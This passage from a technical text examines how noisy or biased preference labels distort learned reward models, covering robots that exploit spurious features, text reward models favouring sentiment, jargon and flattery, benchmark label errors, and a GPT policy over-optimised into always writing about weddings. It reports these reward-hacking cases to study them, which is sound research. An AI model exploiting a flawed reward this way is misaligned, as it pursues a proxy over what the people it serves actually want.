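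The researchers recorded runs that ranged from expert to random and used the true reward to label which run in each pair was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 pairs, then used reinforcement learning to train a robot to maximise the learned reward. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success, true reward | Success, learned reward |
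|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 83% | 10% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 99% | 60% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 97% | 1% |

These failures happened even though every label was correct. In the Feeding data, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face, so moving it further back nearly always brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward backward movement, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast-moving arms had scored slightly better in the training data, and the robot learned to spin. These robots also scored higher under the learned rewards than robots trained on the true reward, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

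Tien and colleagues then removed inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles. In Reacher, this greatly improved performance, which fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs left in. In Feeding, removing them alone didn't help, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

Hiding a relevant input did even more harm. When the Feeding reward model could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The reward model had put too much weight on the relevant inputs it could observe, and some weight on irrelevant ones such as joint angles.

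The researchers simulated several kinds of imperfect annotator. One followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes preferred the worse of two close runs, though only 2.7–2.9% of its labels were wrong. Another flipped 10% of labels at random. A third skipped every pair in which both runs were poor. With noisy labels, the reward models' test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance fell sharply. The annotator that skipped pairs made no wrong labels, but robots trained on its labels also did far worse than those trained on complete data. This resembles the effect of leaving neutral reviews out of a sentiment dataset.

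Noise did more harm when irrelevant inputs were present. Tien and colleagues found that the combination greatly reduced performance in the Feeding task. They also estimated the KL divergence between the situations in the training data and those the robot later sought out. Bradley–Terry noise raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with irrelevant inputs, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. In the Reacher task with the largest dataset, however, the same noise slightly lowered the divergence.

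The researchers also compared the learned rewards with the true one directly, using a distance called EPIC. This distance is zero when two rewards are equivalent, and it depends on the situations used for the comparison.

| Distance from the true reward in Feeding | Noisy labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| In situations from the training data | 0.136 | 0.165 |
| In situations the trained robot reached | 0.164 | 0.130 |

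The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it in the states the robot ended up in. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the learned reward's use of features that happen to correlate with the true reward in the training data. Reinforcement learning then pushes those features to values where the correlation no longer holds. They found the same reversal when they compared a larger network with a smaller one.

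This explains the second row of the table better than the first. The noisy reward may also have had an advantage on the training data because Bradley–Terry mistakes show which runs were close, which helps a model learn how far apart their rewards should be. Clean labels record only which run was better. The differences in the table are also small and come from three training runs per condition on one task.

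### Sentiment and style in text rewards

Researchers can look for spurious features in text by measuring what a trained reward model responds to. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) studied a 435-million-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They compared this model, whose training data included HH-RLHF, with an earlier version trained only on other datasets.

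Researchers used GPT-4 to label every response in HH-RLHF for properties such as helpfulness, eloquence and sentiment, then fitted a linear regression that predicts each response's reward from these properties. The regression includes a separate constant for each pair of responses to absorb the effect of the prompt. Each coefficient estimates how much the reward changes when a response has that property and the other properties stay the same.

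| Property of the response | Before HH-RLHF | After HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Positive sentiment, per step | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Honest | −0.26 | −0.17 |

On a three-level sentiment scale, a positive response scores about 1.5 higher than an equally helpful and harmless negative one, which is nearly three quarters of the reward for being harmless. Most of this preference existed before the model was trained on HH-RLHF. That training strengthened it, and the preferred responses in HH-RLHF were slightly more positive than the rejected ones.

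A weight on sentiment may reflect a real preference for friendly answers. The negative weights on coherence and honesty are harder to defend. They might come from overlap between the properties, since helpful answers are usually coherent and the regression has to divide the shared effect between the two.

After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% before training. Spurious features probably explain only part of this. GPT-4's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of all pairs, and the researchers' own reading confirmed that the two responses were often indistinguishable. Where GPT-4 did favour one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Either many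 of those human labels were wrong, or GPT-4 and the reward model share biases that people don't have.

A rewriting experiment tested sentiment more directly. The language model Mistral 7B reworded a random 1% of the pairs, with instructions to preserve the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Of the properties the researchers tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. If rewording made the preferred response less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by a factor of 1.13. The factor was 1.12 when the rejected response became more positive. (The paper's text has "chosen" for this second result, but the coefficient it reports is for rejected responses.)

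A factor of 1.13 is modest, since it would raise a 10% chance of switching to about 11%. The sentiment labels are also not very reliable, as other language models' labels for the same responses sometimes did not correlate with GPT-4's. SEAL is therefore decent evidence that this reward model gives higher scores to a positive tone, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, for example by turning advice about healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

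The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and on about 40% for flattery. They disagreed much less often on lists, which people also liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

The researchers traced some of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify such small imbalances into strong preferences.

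Some of this amplification comes from counting wins. A feature that wins 54.4% of comparisons and is unrelated to anything else should get a weight of log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18. Even with that small weight, a model will always score the answer with jargon higher when two answers are otherwise equal, so a high win rate doesn't show that the weight is too large. But counting wins can't explain why people and models have opposite preferences. The rewritten answers may contain much heavier jargon than the training data, so a weight that suited ordinary technical writing would overrate them.

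The features a reward model favours depend on its data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* found that ordinary reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer solutions in mathematics, although the usual complaint is that reward models favour long answers. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, the reward models picked flattering answers less often than people did, while general-purpose language models acting as judges picked them 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

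Spurious features also tend to occur together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model for length can shift its reliance to related features, most likely flattery and expressed confidence. In the earlier example, 65% of longer answers win, and the network can't check accuracy. If the developer prevents it from using length, it will predict those wins partly from any other feature that correlates with accuracy. Length also carries some real information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer response.

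### Reading the reward from a model's activity

Measuring a reward model's scores only reveals the features that researchers think to test. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to identify what a model had learned by examining its internal activity. They studied policies rather than reward models, and trained them on a reward with a known formula so that they could compare what the policies had learned with the actual reward.

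The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers added up the ratings of all the words in a text, divided by five, and limited the result to between −10 and 10. They used this reward to train three small GPT-style models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews. The formula is exact but crude, since "great", rated 3.1, adds 0.62 to the reward even in "not great".

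The researchers then trained probes, simple regression models that take a network's internal activity as input, to estimate how positive a value the trained model had learned for each word. For one model, GPT-Neo-125m, the probe's estimate for "precious" was −0.81, although the word's true rating was 2.7. The estimate for "great" was 1.0, and the estimate for "bad" was −2.29, close to its true rating of −2.5.

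Marks and colleagues compared the full rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09 for the three models, and only the last differed significantly from zero. Even at 0.09, the two rankings would agree on the order of only about 55% of pairs.

Taken at face value, the probe results suggest that the models had learned almost nothing about how positive individual words are. Marks and colleagues caution that the probes may be at fault. A linear regression may not recover such fine distinctions from five layers of a network, and its training data was very unbalanced. On two other tasks, where the probes only had to tell good from bad, they were at least 99.8% accurate. However, the probes' estimates were worse for words that the trained models rarely produced, which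 suggests that the models had not learned those ratings well.

The probes also did better than the correlations suggest. They got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. Among the 11 sample words published for GPT-Neo-125m, even "precious" ranked above all five negative words, and Kendall's tau for the sample is about 0.56. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.02 for the same model, unless the researchers calculated it over very different words or contexts. The result for "precious" is weak evidence that the model had learned the reward incorrectly.

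Newer work applies similar tools to reward models. Many of these studies use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, each ideally with one understandable meaning. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model so that developers can trace each score to a few features.

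These methods could reveal features that nobody had thought to test, such as a country name or a flattering phrase. But a feature that separates preferred responses from rejected ones may reflect quality or merely correlate with it, and the autoencoder doesn't show which. Marks and colleagues also warn that autoencoders sometimes produce features that the original model doesn't use.

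## What standard accuracy tests miss

Researchers usually test a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the labelled winner higher. Label noise often looks harmless by this measure. Shen and colleagues call four preference datasets "extremely noise invariant". In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomising a quarter of the training labels lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of test pairs, only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

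Other experiments showed serious damage. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that a Bradley–Terry reward model's best accuracy fell steadily when 10% to 20% of its labels were wrong. Xu and colleagues simulated label flips that depend on the text and found that DPO and a related method, SimPO, quickly lost accuracy and writing quality as flips became more common. Tien and colleagues' robots failed even though the reward models still ranked test pairs well.

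### Random flips and falling confidence

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and LMSYS, a set of votes from a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They flipped training labels at random and found that accuracy fell little until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% flipped.

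| Training data | Opt-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

These percentages make the models look more robust to label noise than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model trained on clean labels is 70% accurate, keeping 95% of that accuracy means falling to 66.5%, which loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% means falling to about 55%, which loses about three quarters. The chat version of Llama2-7B did much better on HH-RLHF than the plain version, but its developers had already trained it on part of that dataset, so having seen the original labels may have helped it.

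On RewardBench, accuracy on chat and safety pairs changed little until 40% of the training labels were wrong. Most of the models did poorly on the harder chat pairs and the reasoning pairs even when trained on clean labels, so those pairs were little help in measuring the effect of noise.

The models' confidence changed much more than their accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the probability the models predicted for the labelled winner moved towards 0.5. Accuracy tests miss this change because a pair that drops from 0.9 to 0.55 still counts as correct.

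Calibration tests can fail to expose label noise. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true, so predictions made with a probability of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. For models trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced calibration error on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086.

Noise can improve calibration by correcting overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns a 0.95 probability to the response it ranks higher but is right only 75% of the time, a gap of 0.20. With 30% of labels flipped, the earlier formula turns 0.95 into 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.68. If accuracy stays the same, the gap shrinks to 0.07. A model that always outputs 0.5 has no calibration error under Shen and colleagues' method, because they count every pair in both orders. A low calibration error therefore doesn't show that a reward model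 has learned much.

### Wu's corrupted reward models

Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting datasets, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He repeated each DeBERTa run five times and each Gemma run three times, and tested every model on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs.

DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, which left it at chance. The average reward margin shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved with 16.3% of labels flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Wu took no measurements between 30% and 50%, so the Gemma estimate depends on the fitted curve.

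Wu describes the accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is fair at 10% noise but not at 30%. DeBERTa started at about 67% accuracy, so losing 4.5 points removed about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. The labels were also noisy before he changed them. If 24% were already wrong, as the dataset's 63% agreement rate could imply, flipping 16.3% of the labels would bring the total to about 32%, because some flips would correct wrong labels. Wu's estimate of the existing noise is lower, at 10–15%.

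Accuracy also misses changes that cancel out. With 10% of the labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not explain all of the difference.

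Comparing the corrupted model directly with one trained on clean labels makes the damage easier to detect. A standard statistical test on the two models' answers detected a difference in 64% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were flipped, and in all of them when 20% were flipped. But developers rarely have a model trained on clean labels.

Wu also reports that the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of the labels flipped. But the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the rewards, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.22 at 10% and 20% flips and 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. The rise up to 30% fits the earlier argument that noise weakens the useful features more than it weakens length. At 50%, the rewards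 were nearly identical, but their order still partly followed length.

The correlations pool responses to different prompts, but Bradley–Terry training only determines differences between responses to the same prompt, so they don't measure how often the longer response in a pair wins.

### Flipping close pairs and clear pairs

In another experiment, Wu flipped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by their margin. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both architectures, while flipping those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the uncorrupted model after the small-margin flips and 23% after the large-margin flips. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns.

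The training loss would lead us to expect the opposite, that flipping the labels of clear pairs does more harm than flipping those of close ones. Imagine a reward model that scores answers by accuracy alone and starts by giving accuracy no weight. Each correctly labeled pair pushes the weight up in proportion to the gap in accuracy between its two answers, and a flipped label pushes it down by the same amount. Suppose there are ten pairs, three with a gap of 0.2, four with a gap of 1 and three with a gap of 3. With correct labels, the pushes total 13.6. Flipping the three closest pairs lowers the total to 12.4, but flipping the three clearest lowers it to −4.4, so the model starts to prefer less accurate answers.

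Wu's result is weak evidence that errors on close pairs are especially harmful. It is hard to interpret because his description of the method leaves out how he measured the margins of the training pairs. Flipping every label in a group also introduces more errors than unsure annotators would, since even random guessing would get about half of those labels right.

### Best-of-n with corrupted scores

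Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. He had each reward model, corrupted or not, pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 responses, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The gain from selection was 0.335 for the uncorrupted model, but it shrank as he flipped more labels and was close to zero at 50%. The score each corrupted model gave its own picks still kept rising with the number of responses.

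Sampling more responses raises the highest reward model score even if the scores are random numbers, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only these scores will therefore see improvement however bad the labels were.

The loss of real gain is less certain because the standard was itself a small reward model trained on noisy labels. The experiment measures agreement with that model rather than with people, and it gives the uncorrupted model an obvious advantage. Flipping half the labels also removes all the information in them, so the lack of gain at 50% is unsurprising. Wu's models are much smaller than the reward models developers typically use, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and larger models may tolerate more noise.

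### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what researchers measure. As shown earlier, randomly flipping fewer than 50% of the labels shrinks the margins but, with enough data, preserves the order within each pair. Accuracy depends only on that order, so researchers who measure accuracy can find little harm where those who measure margins find a lot.

The kind of noise also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that rewards followed the same trend as with noiseless labels even when noise flipped 33.6% of the 300,000 training labels. But the researchers drew the noisy labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which mostly flips labels on pairs with similar rewards. The training loss assumes this kind of noise, so more data can average it out.

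Label flips that follow a pattern can change which answer a reward model ranks first. Suppose careful judges choose the more accurate of two answers 80% of the time, and the more accurate answer is the shorter one in a quarter of pairs. If 15% of all labels are flipped at random, the more accurate answer still wins 71% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. If the same number of flips all fall on pairs where the more accurate answer is shorter, 60% of the labels in those pairs are flipped, and the more accurate answer wins only 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of the time. The reward model then learns to rank the longer, less accurate answer first in a quarter of all pairs, even though the overall noise rate is still 15%.

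*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that depend on length and create a bias towards shorter answers. Xu and colleagues' flips also depend partly on length, which may be one reason they found accuracy less stable than Shen and colleagues did.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels can be wrong too. If a share e of them is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy A agrees with the test labels on e + (1 − 2e)A of the pairs, by the same reasoning as for flipped training labels. With 25% wrong test labels, a model with 90% true accuracy scores 70%, one with 80% scores 65%, and a perfect model scores only 75%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) relates noisy and clean accuracy for tasks with any number of classes.

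Halving the gap also makes it harder to detect. If each model is tested on its own random sample of pairs, the gap between 90% and 80% accuracy equals two standard errors with about 100 pairs per model, while the gap between 70% and 65% requires about 700. If 24% of HH-RLHF's test labels were wrong at random, the 4.5-point loss that Wu measured with 30% of labels flipped would correspond to a true loss of nearly 9 points.

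Patterned errors in test labels can change which model is expected to score higher, while random errors only narrow the differences between models. In the example above, a model that always prefers the more accurate answer agrees with careful judges 80% of the time, and a model that always prefers the longer answer agrees 65%. If the test labels have the same flips as the training labels, the first model scores 71% and the second 74%, so a developer who tests on held-out data from the same biased dataset would choose the worse model.

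Relabelling can reveal such problems. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined 598 images from a difficult photo-recognition test. It accepted the corrected answers as well as the original ones, so no score could fall, and the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for wrong labels in reward-model benchmarks by comparing 114 models' answers to 20,986 questions. Stronger models should normally match a correct label more often than weaker ones. The researchers flagged 874 questions as likely label errors because the opposite pattern fitted the results better. GPT-5.4, which reviewed other models' judgements, classified 81% of the flagged labels as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

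| Benchmark and type of question | Flagged |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hardest chat pairs | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 21% |
| RewardBench, chat | 13% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 10% |
| RM-Bench, hardest mathematics pairs | 3% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | under 1% |

The percentages leave out questions that nearly every model answered the same way. Land and Bikel attribute many errors to mechanical rules. For example, a rule might mark a response as better because it follows a formatting instruction, even if it misses the point of the request. Other errors came from older datasets, and some questions had no single best answer.

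Strong models can also share a weakness. RM-Bench's hardest chat pairs contrast a short, correct answer with a detailed one that contains planted errors, to test whether a model can pick the correct answer despite the other's attractive style. If most strong models prefer the detailed answer, Land and Bikel's method flags a correct label. They acknowledge that the method only shows which labels to review. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a more favourable result for RewardBench. Three annotators relabelled 50 of the pairs that top models most often got wrong, and their majority agreed with 98% of the original labels.

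One reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. It also had the highest benchmark score in the RewardBench 2 paper. Land and Bikel suggest that its 40 million training pairs may have overlapped with the test data, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. They couldn't check because the training data is not public.

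### Tests that reveal more

Margins reveal damage that accuracy misses, and they can also affect training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the texts the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on training time scales with the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

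In one experiment, researchers compressed the differences between a trusted reward model's scores without changing their order. The compressed model ranked outputs exactly as the trusted model did, so it counted as 100% accurate, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with reward models that ranked the policy's own outputs with only 59–66% accuracy. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for the variance of a reward model's scores and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. The experiment included a model designed to be accurate but produce slow improvement, so it doesn't show that accuracy is generally unimportant. With longer training, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and could start to make the policy worse.

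Flipped labels shrink reward margins, which reduces the variance of the rewards. A developer can undo any uniform shrinkage by rescaling the rewards, so a drop in the average margin is a sign that the labels may be noisy, but it doesn't necessarily mean the policy will be worse.

The most direct test is to optimise against the reward and judge the resulting text. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models with different shares of randomly flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward. They measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it followed one of the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and this improvement was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Models with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

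Testing with five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. This is partly because best-of-n ignores the size of the rewards, and because Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, which makes the size matter much less.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) predicts best-of-n results better, with 113 models' scores correlating at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected from 16 candidates. But with PPO, reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. Some high-scoring models did badly because they came from a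 different base model than the policy, which better test labels would not reveal.

### How recent benchmarks check their labels

Recent benchmarks rely less on a single person's preference. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), one part of the benchmark PPE takes its pairs from tests with known answers, so anyone can verify the labels. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used a program to check whether responses followed precise instructions, and read every mathematics example by hand. They kept a factuality label only if two language models independently agreed on it. Even so, Land, who helped build RewardBench 2, and Bikel later flagged about a fifth of its precise-instruction questions.

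Annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models on images and text, agreed more often once researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. This makes the labels more reliable, but the benchmark provides less information about small differences in quality.

RewardBench 2 also includes 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model can therefore lose marks for strongly preferring "red" to "green". An ordinary accuracy test could compare those two answers only if someone were forced to label one of them as better.

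## Steering a text generator with a flawed sentiment reward

In the earlier example, forced labels gave neutral passages about weddings a reward of 0.85 and neutral passages about hospitals a reward of −0.85, a gap of 1.69. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy for this reward multiplies the odds of a wedding passage against a hospital passage by exp(1.69/0.5), or about 30. The table assumes that, before training, the model writes about weddings in 5% of its neutral passages and hospitals in another 5%, and that all other subjects have a reward of 0.

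| KL penalty | Weddings | Hospitals | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| β = 0.5 | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| β = 0.2 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | under 0.1% | 0.4% |

None of these passages is happier than what the original model wrote. A real policy could also write happy passages, which would get a higher reward than neutral ones, but the same bias would favour one kind of happy passage over another. If a wedding also adds 0.85 to the reward of a joyful scene, then at β = 0.1 the odds of a joyful wedding against an equally joyful birthday rise about 4,800-fold.

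### The policy that always wrote about weddings

According to a discussion on an online forum, OpenAI researchers seem to have accidentally optimised a GPT model too far against a positive-sentiment reward. Whatever the prompt, the model's story then ended up describing a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding party.

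In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who had led the team working on human feedback, said he thought the reward came from a weak sentiment predictor that was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. He also contrasted this policy with a model trained to follow instructions, whose reward depends on the user's request, so the best answer varies with the prompt. A sentiment reward depends only on tone, so one ending can be the best for every story. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, so the episode probably happened before then.

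With a log-odds reward, even a small difference in the classifier's confidence could strongly shift what the policy writes about. Suppose the classifier gives text about a wedding a 0.999 probability of being positive and text about a birthday 0.99. At β = 0.5, the policy's odds of writing about a wedding rather than a birthday would increase by a factor of about 100. If the reward were the probability itself, those odds would increase by only about 2%.

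Label noise could create such a gap even if careful judges saw no difference. Suppose they would label every wedding and family reunion scene positive, but hurried annotators mark 1% of the weddings and 5% of the reunions, where people often cry, as negative. The learned rewards are then log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, which at β = 0.5 favours weddings by a factor of 27. The reward is highest for the subject annotators are least likely to misread. Random flips narrow such gaps. If an extra 1% of all labels flipped at random, the factor of 100 between the wedding and the birthday would fall to about 3.

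There is no direct evidence that label noise caused the OpenAI model's preference for weddings. The forum account is second-hand and includes no sample stories, training data or value of β. Christiano offered his explanation as an opinion, and the discussion doesn't mention anyone comparing the classifier's scores for weddings and other happy events. The model might have favoured weddings even without label noise. Many people would rate them among the happiest events, and stories often end with one, so the KL penalty for steering towards a wedding may have been small.

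A reward that scores texts one at a time also cannot express the idea that a wedding is fine in some stories but not in all of them. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, address this by setting targets for the whole output. One of their examples requires every text to be about sports and half of the texts to mention a female character. Of all the distributions that meet the targets, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. It has a familiar form:

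p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …),

where a(x) is the text's original probability, each φ measures a feature of the text, and each λ is a weight. Developers usually choose β by hand, but Khalifa and colleagues fit the weights until the averages reach their targets. In the table above, keeping weddings at 5% with β = 0.5 would take a weight of −1.74 on wedding passages, which slightly more than cancels their bonus of 0.85/0.5 = 1.69.

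If every text must meet a yes-or-no condition, the formula discards the texts that fail and keeps the others in their original proportions. If the condition is that the classifier labels the text positive, the wedding and the birthday both pass, and the classifier's extra confidence about weddings no longer matters. Misclassifications still matter, because the formula discards any happy scene that the classifier labels negative. A developer can set a target for weddings only after noticing that there are too many of them.

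### Noisy human choices against a review classifier

The experiment by Ziegler and colleagues is much better documented. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained with a classifier of Amazon reviews in 77% of contexts. Both policies continued book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 more. The classifier had six layers and learned from equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The labellers picked the happiest of four continuations. They were told to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator as well as the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative.

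The human labels were very noisy. To measure agreement, the researchers compared choices on 100 sets of continuations written by the original model.

| Pair of judges | Chose the same continuation |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% |
| An author and a labeller | 44% |
| Two authors | 62% |

(The main text of the paper gives 38% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but its detailed table gives that figure for pairs of labellers.)

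Suppose each set has one best continuation, and a judge who misses it picks one of the other three at random. Agreement of 38% between two labellers then implies that a labeller finds the best continuation 56% of the time, and agreement of 62% between two authors implies that an author finds it 78% of the time. These rates predict 47% agreement between an author and a labeller, within the margin of error of the measured 44%. On these assumptions, about 44% of the training labels were wrong. Many of the sets probably had no clear winner, though, because all four continuations came from the same model. The researchers say that similar outputs have no unambiguous right answer.

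Even so, after a policy was trained on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its writing to the original model's in 88% of contexts. A policy trained on 20,000 choices won 52% of its comparisons with the first, a margin that chance could explain.

The training procedure probably made the noise less harmful. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward to a variance of 1 and adjusted β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 10. These two steps undo any uniform shrinkage of the reward margins but not uneven shrinkage or errors that follow a pattern.

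The Amazon labels were probably much cleaner. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 3.9% were wrong in a different selection of reviews. The experiment therefore suggests that noisy labels of the right thing can be more useful than cleaner labels of a proxy. But besides the mismatch between reviews and fiction, the comparison has three other weaknesses that could explain some or all of the result. First, the reward model for the human labels started from a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that had already been trained on books, while the classifier was a far smaller network. Second, the final judges came from the same pool of labellers who had supplied the training choices. They could have favoured the policy trained on human labels for matching their habits, including the rule about explicit text, which the review classifier had never learned. Third, the researchers describe the classifier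 reward mainly through experiments with a smaller GPT-2 and a KL target of 8. If the policy in the final comparison came from those experiments, it started from a weaker text generator.

Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to have the people who trained a policy also evaluate it, because their ratings show only that the policy has learned to please them. A fairer test would train the same network on both kinds of label and have new people judge the results.

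When the researchers removed the KL penalty, the policy trained on the classifier's score produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily" and "Love this ride instantly tightly". Words like "easily" and "instantly" suit a review of a kitchen gadget better than a happy scene in a novel, which supports the idea that the classifier measured product satisfaction. With the penalty in place, the policy wrote normal sentences, so this flaw in the reward would have been harder to see.

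The researchers also used the classifier to simulate a labeller who always picks the continuation with the higher score. It took 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices to train a policy that scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's reward. That is several times the number of human choices that was enough for good results, even though the human choices were noisy. Success was measured differently in the two cases, but ordinary happiness may have been easier for GPT-2 to learn than the peculiarities of a review classifier. Earlier research had shown that language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples.

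### A reward with its sign reversed

Reversing every label in a preference dataset gives a noise rate of 100%. The recorded probability changes from σ(Δ) to 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), so the reward model learns every margin Δ at full size but with the wrong sign. Completely reversed labels are therefore much more dangerous than random ones (a noise rate of 50%), which would give a policy no reason to change in any particular direction.

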